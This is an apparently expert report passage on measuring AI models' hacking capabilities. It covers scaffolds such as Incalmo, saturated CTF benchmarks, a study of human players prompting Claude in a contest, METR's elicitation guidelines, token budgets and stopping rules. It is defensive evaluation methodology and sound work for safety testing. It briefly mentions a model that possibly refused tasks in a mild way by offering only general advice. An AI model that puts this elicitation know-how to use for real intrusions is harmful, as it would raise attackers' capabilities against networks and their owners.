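Specialist tools have greatly improved results on larger targets. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 computers each. With a command line and a prompt written with a security expert's help, the model captured an important machine or file in 3 networks. It succeeded in 37 when it used Incalmo, a toolkit in which the model chooses a task, such as scanning a network, and expert-written software carries it out. Both setups drew on specialists,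 so the comparison suggests that their knowledge helped much more in the tools than in the prompt.

The model and the toolkit together produced the 37 successes. When Singer and colleagues had language models carry out the individual tasks instead of the expert-written software, the models did badly. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the research, also acknowledges that some of the tools were made with the test scenarios in mind. The networks had no active defenders. A profile of a lone novice should still count such toolkits among the attacker's possible resources, because Singer and colleagues published Incalmo, and a novice who could never have written it might be able to download it.

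### What became of the benchmarks

Meta released a successor, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), four months after the original tests. Naptime became a project called Big Sleep. According to Willison (2024), Big Sleep found a previously unreported flaw in the database software SQLite in time for its developers to fix it before release.

InterCode-CTF is now too easy for leading models. *Capture the Flags* (2026) tested models from the first half of 2025 on the benchmark's 20 challenges with Python solutions, and the models reliably solved 19. The benchmark is still useful for testing small models that run on a user's own computer, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

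A harder set, Cybench, takes its 40 challenges from professional-level contests. According to *CT0* (2026), the best systems went from solving under 20% of a subset to more than 80% in two years, by which point the test could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Similarly, *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that the best models solved nearly all medium-to-hard challenges in AISI's own tests in February 2026.

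A saturated benchmark can still yield information through its logs. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used a language model as a judge to compare pairs of logs from tasks that both agents had solved. Predictions of each model's performance on harder tasks based on these comparisons had about a fifth of the error of predictions based on the saturated scores alone. For hacking tasks, hiding the models' tool use made the error about four times as large. The method is not always reliable, because judges calibrated on late-2024 models underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

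### Choosing tools for a new evaluation

Stronger models need less help from specialists, but that help can still determine whether they succeed. In Anthropic's tests on a simulation of the 2017 break-in at the credit bureau Equifax, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed with standard security tools but succeeded with the Incalmo toolkit. The later Sonnet 4.5 succeeded with standard tools in two of five trials. On five of the nine networks Anthropic tried, however, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without Incalmo.

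Specialist tools can also lower a model's score. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to coordinate Naptime's many parts. On memory corruption, even Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly lower in one attempt with Naptime than with Meta's prompt and the crash detector (0.22 against 0.27 with the shortcut removed). It scored higher with Naptime only when it had more attempts.

A scaffold built for security work may also restrict a model too much. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model in several scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. It solved 15 in each of two general coding agents and 7 in CAI, a security scaffold with a small set of tools and firm limits on cost and turns. The researchers' own company makes CAI, so favouritism probably doesn't explain its lower score. The agent ran about 12 commands per challenge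 in CAI and about 250 in Claude Code, one of the general agents. CAI's 100-turn limit therefore probably wasn't the main obstacle, but the study can't show what was.

The scaffolds did not all solve the same challenges. A minimal scaffold of about 1,300 lines solved two that neither general agent solved. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that combining different scaffolds is best, but their four main scaffolds together solved 17 challenges, only two more than the best one alone. Four attempts with a single good scaffold might have solved as many.

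The log of a failed run can give an evaluator some idea of what a model lacks. A model that needs specialist tools tends to choose reasonable goals but execute them poorly. It identifies a promising target, writes a faulty command and then tries small variations on it. Singer and colleagues examined the logs of an expert-prompted agent and found that 6 to 41% of the relevant tasks failed in this way, depending on the model and network. Between 47 and 90% of the agent's activity was irrelevant to the goal. Long outputs also caused problems, with one command returning over 30,000 characters. In Anthropic's Equifax test, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own computer, decided that the environment was too restricted and gave up before it had looked for the target. Its success with Incalmo showed that it could plan an attack, although a reader of that log alone might have concluded otherwise.

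When the tools are too restrictive, the log is more likely to show the scaffold blocking good ideas. The agent may call a program that isn't installed, or the scaffold may reject a correct command because of its format. The run may also end too soon, as when Palisade's agent found a flag but had no turns left to submit it. The remedy is to loosen the scaffold, and adding another specialist tool could make the problem worse.

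Some failures have neither cause. Wei and colleagues saw agents issue the same command repeatedly, and extra turns alone did little to fix this. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a model that gave general advice about how to approach a challenge without taking any of the steps, which testers thought might be a mild form of refusal. And with a setup like Meta's, testers can't diagnose a failure when the entire log is one wrong string.

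The safest check is to rerun the failed tasks with the same model in both a specialist toolkit and a plain command line, with the same budget and number of attempts for each. If the model succeeds only with the toolkit, it needed the toolkit's built-in expertise, whereas success only with the command line means the toolkit was holding it back. Reading the logs well may also take a specialist. Singer and colleagues had to work out correct solutions by hand to tell which of the agent's commands were relevant, and a generalist without those solutions could easily mistake a nearly successful attack for aimless activity.

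## Subject knowledge and skill with AI in a live hacking contest

Every run with a scaffold draws on its builders' knowledge, but many testers question a model directly and decide what to do with its answers. Researchers studied people doing this at a 24-hour university hacking contest and published the results in February 2026. They recorded the players' subject knowledge and skill with AI separately. They also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges with the same models, to compare the models' results with and without human players.

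### The players and their scores

The contest had 95 players in small teams and 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points. The challenges included cryptography, web security, recovering hidden data from files, and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

Forty-one players joined the study and, before the contest, rated their own knowledge of security and experience with AI. The researchers gave them a chat assistant with a choice of three Anthropic models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The assistant could search a library of hacking reference material, but players submitted the flags themselves. The researchers collected 2,299 messages in 168 chat logs from 38 of the players. The contest platform recorded who submitted each flag, so the researchers could score individuals as well as teams.

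| Security knowledge (self-rated) | Skill with AI (self-rated) | Individual results |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | The highest scores in the study |
| Low | High | 64% reached intermediate to high scores, and 91% solved more than one challenge |
| At least intermediate | Novice or none | Two of three people solved at most one challenge |
| None | None | 85% solved at most one challenge |

These percentages describe very few people. The 64% and 91% match 7 and 10 players out of 11, and the 85% matches 11 out of 13 or 17 out of 20. Even so, the effect of skill with AI among players who knew little about security is too large to explain by luck. If that skill made no difference, a gap as wide as 10 of 11 against 2 of 13 would occur less than once in a thousand contests.

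Only three people in the study were security experts who lacked skill with AI. Two of them did badly, but if one of those two had solved one more challenge, most of the group would have done well. The study therefore can't show how much subject knowledge helps without skill with AI.

Self-ratings are also a rough measure. Players who call themselves good with AI may be better programmers, or more persistent. Teamwork makes individual scores less reliable too. The researchers checked each flag against the chat logs to see who had worked on the challenge, but they couldn't always tell whose idea had solved it. If a team put its most practised AI user in charge of the assistant, that person may have received credit for what the others worked out.

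Experience in earlier contests was a weak predictor of individual scores. Eight of the ten highest-scoring individuals had attended two or fewer earlier contests, and four of those eight had attended none. Nearly all of the eight rated their security knowledge as at least intermediate. One of them, who had attended one earlier contest, earned 60% of a high-scoring three-person team's points.

### What skilled users did differently

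One member of the research team spent more than 170 hours labelling the chat logs by what players asked for, how well they asked and whether each task succeeded. Players who rated their skill with AI highly succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those who rated it low. The skilled players used recognised prompting techniques more often (66% against 23%), most commonly working through a challenge with the model in several steps. The model made errors more often for the unskilled players (42% against 17%), and almost all its refusals occurred in their chats. For example, one player triggered the model's safeguards by asking for a target's social security number.

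The gap between 62% and 27% probably overstates the effect of skill, because players chose their own tasks. A task could be anything from a single command to an entire challenge. High-scoring teams often handed over whole challenges at the start, then split the remaining ones into smaller parts. Weaker teams started with smaller parts and gave the model larger tasks as the contest went on. The success rates also leave out 221 of the 663 completed tasks, because the logs didn't show how they turned out. The coder relabelled 50 logs three weeks later and mostly agreed with the original labels, but a second coder might have disagreed. The individual scores are better evidence, since everyone faced the same 17 challenges.

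Subject knowledge helped in a different way. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed six of the logs and found that expert players told the model what they suspected and what they had seen so far. They also gave it details it couldn't have got itself, such as error messages from their own computers. One high-scoring team noticed that the delays in a server's replies seemed deliberate, and told the model. A player who didn't know that a delay can be a clue would have had no reason to mention it.

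A team could supply this knowledge on one challenge but not on another. On a hard puzzle about a device's built-in software, one team asked the model pointed questions and solved the whole first part, getting further than any of the agents. On an easier programming puzzle, the same team only pasted in the challenge text and did no better than the agents.

On hard challenges, players with little security knowledge often fell into what the researchers call "rabbit holes". They gave the model too little context, it chose a wrong approach, and they used many messages refining it. Few players stopped to check. In the survey before the contest, most said they preferred to understand the model's code fully before running it. During the contest, however, players took a median of 23 seconds after receiving a command or piece of code to paste back its output, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggested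 commands. Even players with high expertise worked this way. A person who does so adds little to the model's work beyond the delay from copying and pasting. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, which draws on several years of contest records, likewise describes a widening gap between people's ability to use AI and their ability to supervise it.

Some of the lowest-scoring players kept asking the model to solve the same challenge, hoping for a better answer. Repetition can work when the attempts are independent, as they were in Naptime, but these players stayed in one conversation, so the earlier wrong answers remained in the model's context. The researchers report that repeating a request succeeded 13% of the time, about half the usual rate for novices. This figure is doubtful because their appendix defines it as the share of repeated requests that failed.

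Other novices did much better. One player with no security background asked the model to explain things, used the answers to give it better tasks, and came second among players with no experience. The player later said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

### The same models without the players

The researchers tested four agents with each of the three models. Each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge, and the spending limit rose with each attempt. For Sonnet 4.5, the limits were $3, $5 and $10.

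| Agent | Solved with Sonnet 4.5 (of 17) | Solved with Opus 4.1 | Solved with Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code (general coding agent) | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent (built for CTF challenges) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent (built for CTF challenges) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With Sonnet 4.5, the proprietary agent scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It used $95 worth of computing. The researchers reported that it ran for about four hours, but their averages for each type of challenge add up to nearly 15 hours. Claude Code scored 4,600 points with the same model, enough to tie for third.

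The researchers conclude that players' poor prompts and missing context often limited the results more than the models' reasoning did. The agents' scores partly support this, since only the winning team beat the best agent, which ran on a model that every player in the study could use. But the agents could also run commands directly, while players had to copy them out of a chat window. More than half the contestants weren't in the study, so some of the teams that the agents beat may not have used the assistant. The researchers could have separated the effect of prompting from that of the chat window by giving some of the players Claude Code.

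They also call the model the main bottleneck, but in their results the scaffold mattered just as much. The number of solved challenges ranged from 3 to 12 across agents running Sonnet 4.5, and also from 3 to 12 across models in the proprietary agent. A good scaffold still needed a strong model, since no agent solved more than three challenges with Haiku 3.5.

The agents built for CTF challenges did worst with the stronger models because they restricted what the model could do. They gave the model custom commands or a fixed set of tools, whereas the other two agents let it use an ordinary terminal and install whatever it needed. The NYU agent's network tool couldn't hold an interactive session with a website, and the agent failed both web challenges with every model. The restrictive security scaffold that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested on Cybench also did badly.

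These results are not evidence that security specialists build worse agents. The team behind the proprietary agent had been among the best in an AI-only hacking contest and had chosen to give the model ordinary tools. The test also favoured some agents. The proprietary agent's developers ran it themselves on a powerful 64-core server, while the others ran on much smaller machines. Claude Code's score came from the best of six prompts. These differences could easily explain a lead of 12 to 11, though probably not one of 11 to 3.

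### Returning to the five failures

The proprietary agent had failed five challenges. Its developers retried them in assisted runs, and the agent solved two of them. This raised its score from 4,900 to 5,700 points, enough to win the contest.

The researchers describe one of the two in detail. The agent had to recover a password from a program with a graphical window, but its test computer had no display. Without help, it used up its budget trying to run the program. In the assisted run, someone with reverse-engineering experience told it to study the program's code instead, and supplied a list of common passwords that a firewall had stopped it from downloading. After checking that the agent had understood the decryption correctly, the helper prompted it to look more widely through the code. The agent found that it had to reproduce thousands of calls to a random-number function, did so, and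 recovered the flag.

Only some of this help drew on expertise. Anyone could have supplied the password list, and a better-prepared test computer would have made it unnecessary. Someone with no knowledge of security might have noticed that the agent was repeating itself, but probably wouldn't have known what it should try next. To write the final prompt, the helper had to understand the program well enough to tell that the decryption was right and something else was missing. The extra 800 points therefore reflect repairs to the test as well as contributions to the solution, and evaluators need a way of counting help that distinguishes the two.

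The developers didn't report rerunning the five challenges without help, so additional attempts could account for some of the gain. Repeated attempts can raise scores a great deal. In Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of a set of known software flaws with one attempt and a $2 limit per flaw, and 66.7% with 30 attempts and no such limit.

Luck is a less likely explanation here. The agent had already had up to three attempts at each challenge, and none of the 12 combinations of agent and model had solved any of the five. At most one human team had solved each of them. More attempts also wouldn't have given the test computer a display. The most informative control would have been a run with a display and the password list but no advice. If the agent had succeeded, that would have meant the test environment had caused the original failure, while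 another failure would have made the helper's expertise the more likely reason for the later success.

A 2025 student competition gives some further support for assisted runs. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 teams that could choose how to use AI on 16 challenges. The 17 teams that worked with a model step by step solved 2.7 challenges on average. Two teams with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and three teams that combined the two methods averaged 7.7. Teams able to build an agent were probably stronger to begin with, and the five teams that used agents are too few to establish whether the method made the difference. One of the teams working step by step solved eight challenges, more than either team that used only autonomous agents.

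### Measuring the two skills outside hacking

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, measured people's abilities instead of relying on self-ratings. They analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and others with one of two language models. The correlation between ability without AI and ability with it was 0.34, where 1 would mean that one perfectly predicted the other. It was 0.64 among people who had answered twice as many questions alone. The second figure is probably more accurate because it uses a more precise measure of each person's ability. Even then, at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI was unrelated to ability without it.

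Riedl and Weidmann found that people whose prompts took account of what the model knew did better with AI, but found no clear sign that these people did better without it. The expert players in the hacking contest similarly gave the model details it lacked, although they also needed to know which details mattered. Ability still helped people who had a model, but only about half as much as it helped people without one. Riedl and Weidmann's study used short questions and older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, so the proportions may be quite different for a long hacking task.

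Subject knowledge looks more important in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. Novices at a task achieved verified success, meaning success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users with intermediate or higher expertise. Most of the benefit thus came from a working knowledge of the subject rather than deep mastery. In sessions where something had clearly gone wrong, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, while everyone else did so 5 to 7% of the time.

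However, a language model rated the users' expertise from the same transcripts that it used to judge success. It based the ratings on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. All of these could equally be signs of skill with AI. A user may also look more expert because the session is going well. The analysis shows that people who direct an agent knowledgeably get better results, but it can't separate the effects of subject knowledge and skill with AI. Results from the much larger NeuroGrid hacking contest are similarly ambiguous. Experienced teams gained a good deal from AI and less-skilled teams did worse, according to SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026).

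### Hiring and using testers

Security credentials reveal little about skill with AI, so evaluators should test candidates' security knowledge and their skill with AI before hiring them. Each candidate could solve some security problems alone and some comparable ones with a model. A third set, also solved with the model but from a field the candidate doesn't know, would better isolate their skill with AI. The test needs a fair number of problems, because Riedl and Weidmann considered three questions answered alone too few to rank individuals.

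How long someone has used AI is a poor substitute for such a test. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations only 3 to 5 percentage points more often than newer users. That difference may partly reflect who signs up early and who keeps using the product.

If no candidate has both skills, evaluators can pair a security specialist with someone practised in using AI. The contest gives some reason to think this would work, since the specialist could supply context and notice unproductive approaches while the other person handled the prompts. But the study did not compare such pairs with individuals who had both skills. A specialist who doesn't know what information the model needs may also not think to mention it.

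Evaluators who recruit novices to represent a lone attacker should decide how much skill with AI those novices need. If they recruit only people who lack both security knowledge and skill with AI, most may solve almost nothing, as in the contest. The evaluators would then miss how much an attacker who knows just as little about security could do with more AI practice.

To test the most a model can do, it makes sense to start with autonomous runs and save specialists' time for the failures. The proprietary agent solved 12 challenges for less than $100, which left five for people to examine. Evaluators should keep the autonomous score separate from the score after specialists' help, because revisiting only the failures can raise a score but never lower it.

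The contest's exact figures are out of date. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. Models this strong would probably solve more of the 17 challenges unaided, so evaluators would need harder ones to find out whether a specialist still helps.

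## How many hours and how many teams

Expertise affects which improvements a team thinks of, but working time limits how many it can try, so even an expert team can stop too early. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a 2025 post from AISI, warns that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much each extra unit of engineering effort would add. Evaluators who have two weeks before a model's release can't spend a year measuring this, so they need a way to estimate it.

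Testers need to record staff hours separately from computing budget. One engineer may spend 40 hours improving an agent that then gets a million tokens per task, while another may spend two hours on an agent that gets 50 million. If both agents score badly, the first may need more tokens and the second more engineering time.

### Estimating the effect of work not yet done

In 2024, METR published elicitation guidelines to help evaluators estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work first. Other people may well do it later, since a thief can train a stolen model further and the users of a popular model will try far more prompts than any test team.

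The procedure starts with basic elicitation. Evaluators train the model to follow instructions and use tools, if its developer hasn't already done so. They also give it a command line, room to reason and a way to manage tasks too long for it to hold in memory. The model shouldn't be noticeably worse at these basics than earlier models.

The evaluators then run the agent on a set of practice tasks, read the failures and sort them by how easily more work would fix them.

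| METR's term | Meaning | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix would work on almost any task | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and rerun, repair the run and continue, or count it as a success |
| Real | There is no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then let any remaining failures stand |
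| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task might cause problems on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the practice tasks and let any remaining failures stand |

Evaluators can stop working on the practice tasks once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the spurious failures and the five biggest causes of failure. They then run the agent on a reserved set of tasks and explain each failure in writing, so that an outsider can check how they treated it. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. METR suggests that another team later test this declaration by trying to do so.

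The number of spurious failures gives an estimate of what a longer evaluation would find. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 reserved tasks, and the evaluators judge 30 of its 60 failures to be spurious. If they count all 30 as successes, as the guidelines allow, the estimate is 70. But an agent that gets past one mistake may make another. If q is the share of repaired runs that go on to succeed, then:

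estimated score = tasks solved + q × spurious failures

METR's 2024 evaluation of GPT-4o provides a rough value for q. METR judged 78 of 152 failures spurious, 68 real and 6 tradeoffs. It then picked ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion, rewound each to that point, generated several possible next actions and continued with the first that didn't contain the mistake. Four of the ten runs succeeded. Three of the other six got stuck repeating an action until their tokens ran out.

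With q at 0.4, the estimate in the example falls from 70 to 52. But ten runs are very few, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, which gives estimates between 44 and 62. METR also chose a type of mistake it expected to be easy to fix. Some of the four successes may have come simply from giving the agent another chance, since METR reported no comparison runs that it rewound without filtering out the mistake.

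### Where the sorting can go wrong

Under METR's criteria, an attentive person with no special knowledge of the field should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure in the agent's behaviour. Failures caused by a lack of technical knowledge count as real. The estimate therefore covers what more hours of general engineering would achieve, but may miss what a specialist could add. For example, evaluators who had never seen the Incalmo toolkit could reasonably have counted as real most of the failures it later fixed.

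Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and call a real failure spurious. An agent that stops with most of its tokens unused looks easy to fix, because the scaffold could prompt it to continue. But if it stopped because it couldn't generate another approach, extra turns won't help, and counting the run as a success makes the score too high. Two people could sort the same failures separately to measure how much the result depends on the sorter. Evaluators should also repair and rerun a random sample of the failures they call spurious, to estimate q from their own tasks.

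A developer who wants a low score has a reason to label failures as real. METR partly guards against this in its guidelines, which advise that evaluators' choices about which runs to exclude or repeat shouldn't lower the total score. METR had not tested whether its categories work as expected, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it evaluated OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities.

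### METR's early experiment with extra work

METR published an experiment alongside the guidelines to estimate how much further work might add. The models date from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. METR ran a series of agents on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and difficult factual questions. The first agent used GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. Later agents used the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold.

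METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold, adding tools for editing files, browsing the web and viewing images. In the most elaborate agent, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best.

OpenAI's training raised the success rate from about 5% to 30%, a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding. METR's own work raised it another 8 points, to 38%, but that gain was not statistically significant. METR also made a similar series of agents from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and replacing that model with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold raised the success rate by about as much as OpenAI's training had.

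METR concluded that evaluators should train a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before testing it. It also tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to find once someone has done that training well. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained GPT-4, so the 5% is probably too low and the estimate of OpenAI's contribution too high. The estimate of METR's contribution may be too low, because METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left many obvious techniques untried.

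The experiment doesn't show how much each hour of work improved results, because METR didn't report how long either organisation worked. More work on a scaffold doesn't necessarily help. With the same model, two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

### Returns to staff hours and tokens since 2025

Recent evidence on staff hours is limited. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), less than a week of elicitation noticeably improved the agent's performance on practice tasks, but the report doesn't quantify the improvement. One change was to omit the model's earlier reasoning from the history it received at each step. METR called its elicitation "only moderate" and noted that nobody can prove that an elicitation technique can't be improved.

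A later comparison, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), suggests that the purpose of the work matters more than the number of hours. It compared two coding products, each developed for a particular family of models, with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each product gave a longer time horizon than the scaffold. Claude Code beat the simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

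The developers of Claude Code and Codex had mostly been working on interactive use, in which people usually check on the work, whereas the agents in METR's tests ran alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user. METR also thought that modest changes, such as prompting the agents not to give up early, might improve their scores.

The evidence on tokens is much better. AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 can productively use 10 to 50 times the usual token budget on hacking tasks. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's hacking suite were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of larger budgets in several fields. The table gives average gains for six models, and the last column, calculated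 from those gains, puts them on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 |
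| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 |

A budget increase of only about a third raised TerminalBench scores by 1.3 points, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath figure is less certain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems.

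Newer models usually gain more from large token budgets, so an evaluator who uses the same small budget every year will increasingly underestimate the newest models. AISI estimated time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. For models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

### Several teams instead of one

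Extra hours help less if a team keeps overlooking the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had found. Evaluators can look for abilities that one team missed by giving several teams the same model and tasks.

Suppose a team has a 40% chance of finding an important improvement in 40 hours. Three independent teams have a 1 − 0.6³ = 78% chance that at least one finds it. A single team working 120 hours would have the same chance if each 40-hour block were independent of the others. In practice, that team would save time by setting up the agent only once, but would keep any mistaken assumptions it began with. Three teams are the better choice when they approach the problem differently, but they lose much of that advantage if they all start from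 the same public scaffold.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how Palisade Research tried to recruit such teams through hacking contests. Palisade invited AI developers to enter autonomous agents alongside human teams in two events in March 2025. The first had 403 registered teams and a $7,500 prize pool to attract AI entrants. The second had more than 8,000 teams.

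| Agent | Entered by | First event (of 20 challenges) | Second event (of 62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Security startup | 19 | 20 |
| FCT | AI company | 19 | – |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 19 | – |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual | 14 | – |
| Claude Code with a hacking prompt | Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 2 |
| Aider | Palisade | – | 3 |

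CAI came 20th in the first event, which put it in the top 5% of registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge. In the second event it came 859th, which Petrov and Volkov describe as the top 10%, or the top 21% of teams that solved at least one challenge.

The first event is clearer evidence for trying several scaffolds than for recruiting several teams. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that React&Plan, the agent it had developed on InterCode-CTF, would solve about half the challenges. React&Plan solved 14, five fewer than the best outside agents. But Palisade also matched those agents by giving Claude Code a prompt for hacking challenges. If Palisade had entered only React&Plan, the outside teams would have seemed much more valuable.

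CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their scaffold, while Imperturbable's developer spent 17 hours adapting existing tools, including Claude Code. The 17 hours exclude the time other people spent building those tools. Both agents solved 19 of 20 challenges. The test was too easy to show whether CAI's extra hours produced a better agent.

The second event was harder, and CAI was the only outside AI entrant. It solved 20 challenges, compared with 5 for Palisade's best agent. About two thirds of the challenges required contact with another computer, which Palisade's setup wasn't designed to handle. This looks like what METR calls a spurious failure, and a practice run on similar challenges would probably have revealed the problem. An evaluator who had seen only Palisade's results could still have badly underestimated what AI agents could do.

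The $7,500 understates the full cost of a contest, since CAI's 500 hours alone would cost $25,000 at $50 an hour. Recruiting teams was also difficult. Palisade invited 14 groups and only two accepted, neither of them among the nine security startups on its list. The other outside teams came forward themselves. Tasks too sensitive to publish don't suit a public contest, so a government testing AI for biological weapons capabilities would need to hire several vetted teams instead.

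The best of several results is partly due to luck. If five equally good agents each attempt the same tasks, one will probably score above its true average. The organisers should rerun the winning agent on new tasks before reporting its score.

### When to stop

A fixed period, such as the 20 business days suggested in the EU Code, can end while scores are still rising. It's better to measure progress at intervals and set a stopping rule in advance. Someone outside the team can run each version of the agent on reserved tasks and tell the team only whether to continue. The model, the tasks, the token budget and the number of attempts should stay the same throughout. Under one workable rule, the team stops when all of these hold:

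- the last doubling of staff hours added less than 3 points out of 100
- the team has fixed every spurious failure it found on the practice tasks
- the last two versions also score within 3 points of each other with a much larger token budget

The 3-point limit allows for chance variation. If about ten of 100 tasks switch between success and failure at random, the total will typically shift by about 3 points. Averaging five runs per task reduces this shift to about 1.4 points.

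McFadyen and colleagues use a stricter limit for tokens. They treat the curve as level if the score rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is 0.3 points between half the budget and the full budget. They can measure such a small change because both scores come from the same runs, counted at different moments. The same limit is impractical for staff hours because each new version of an agent needs fresh runs.

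In an invented example, two teams work on the same model with 10 million tokens per task.

| Staff hours | Team A's score | Team B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 44 | 38 |
| 40 | 51 | 47 |
| 80 | 52 | 55 |

Team A's last 40 hours added one point, so more of the same work with the same token budget would probably add little. This doesn't establish that 52 is the model's limit, and Team B's score of 55 suggests that the limit is higher.

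Team B has gained 8 or 9 points each time its hours doubled, so its evaluators can say only that the model can score at least about 55. In a 2026 review of ways to measure agents, METR notes that a score "at the plateau" has no clear meaning if the curve never levels off, and suggests measuring the rate of improvement in such cases. Team B should therefore report 55 and a gain of about 8 points per doubling. The trained specialist in the earlier attacker profile has 240 hours, three times what Team B spent. If the trend continued, tripling the hours would add about 13 points, for a score of about 68. This is only a projection, and the trend must end eventually because the score can't exceed 100.

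Before Team A stops, its evaluators need to check its last two versions with more tokens.

| Team A's agent | 10 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| After 40 staff hours | 51 | 58 |
| After 80 staff hours | 52 | 66 |

With the larger budget, the last 40 hours added eight points. Perhaps the team had taught the agent to keep notes, which helps only in long runs. Team A should continue working with 50 million tokens per task. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks.

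A curve can also level off because turns or time are limited, or because the agent handles long histories badly. Even a genuine plateau can have different causes. On AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack, McFadyen and colleagues saw both the oldest and the newest of five models level off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, was already completing most of the steps.

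The record of hours should also list the ideas that failed. AISI asks its researchers to report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the same attempts. The list also helps readers judge a flat curve, because a team that tried 30 ideas in its last 40 hours has better grounds for stopping than one that tried three.

Computing can now replace some of this staff time. Wei and colleagues, for example, had agents rewrite their own instructions. Evaluators who use this method should count the tokens spent on rewriting in the computing budget and separately record the hours staff spend on setup.

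## Helping an agent during a run and counting the help

An agent sometimes remains stuck on the same tasks despite extra staff hours and a larger token budget. Evaluators can then help it during the run to find out how close it was to succeeding. If it succeeds after one sentence from a specialist, the model was missing much less than if the specialist had to do half the work.

Help is hard to measure. In the university hacking contest, for example, nobody can tell how much of the agent's gain from assisted runs came from technical advice.

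### Five kinds of help

The kinds of help below run roughly from smallest to largest.

| Help | Example in a hacking test | What a later success shows | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a stuck process | Restarting a crashed test server | The agent can do the task when that obstacle is absent | What broke, and whether a real attacker would face it too |
| Giving a hint | "Look at the login page again" | The agent can finish once someone points it in the right direction | The exact words, the step, and what the helper knew |
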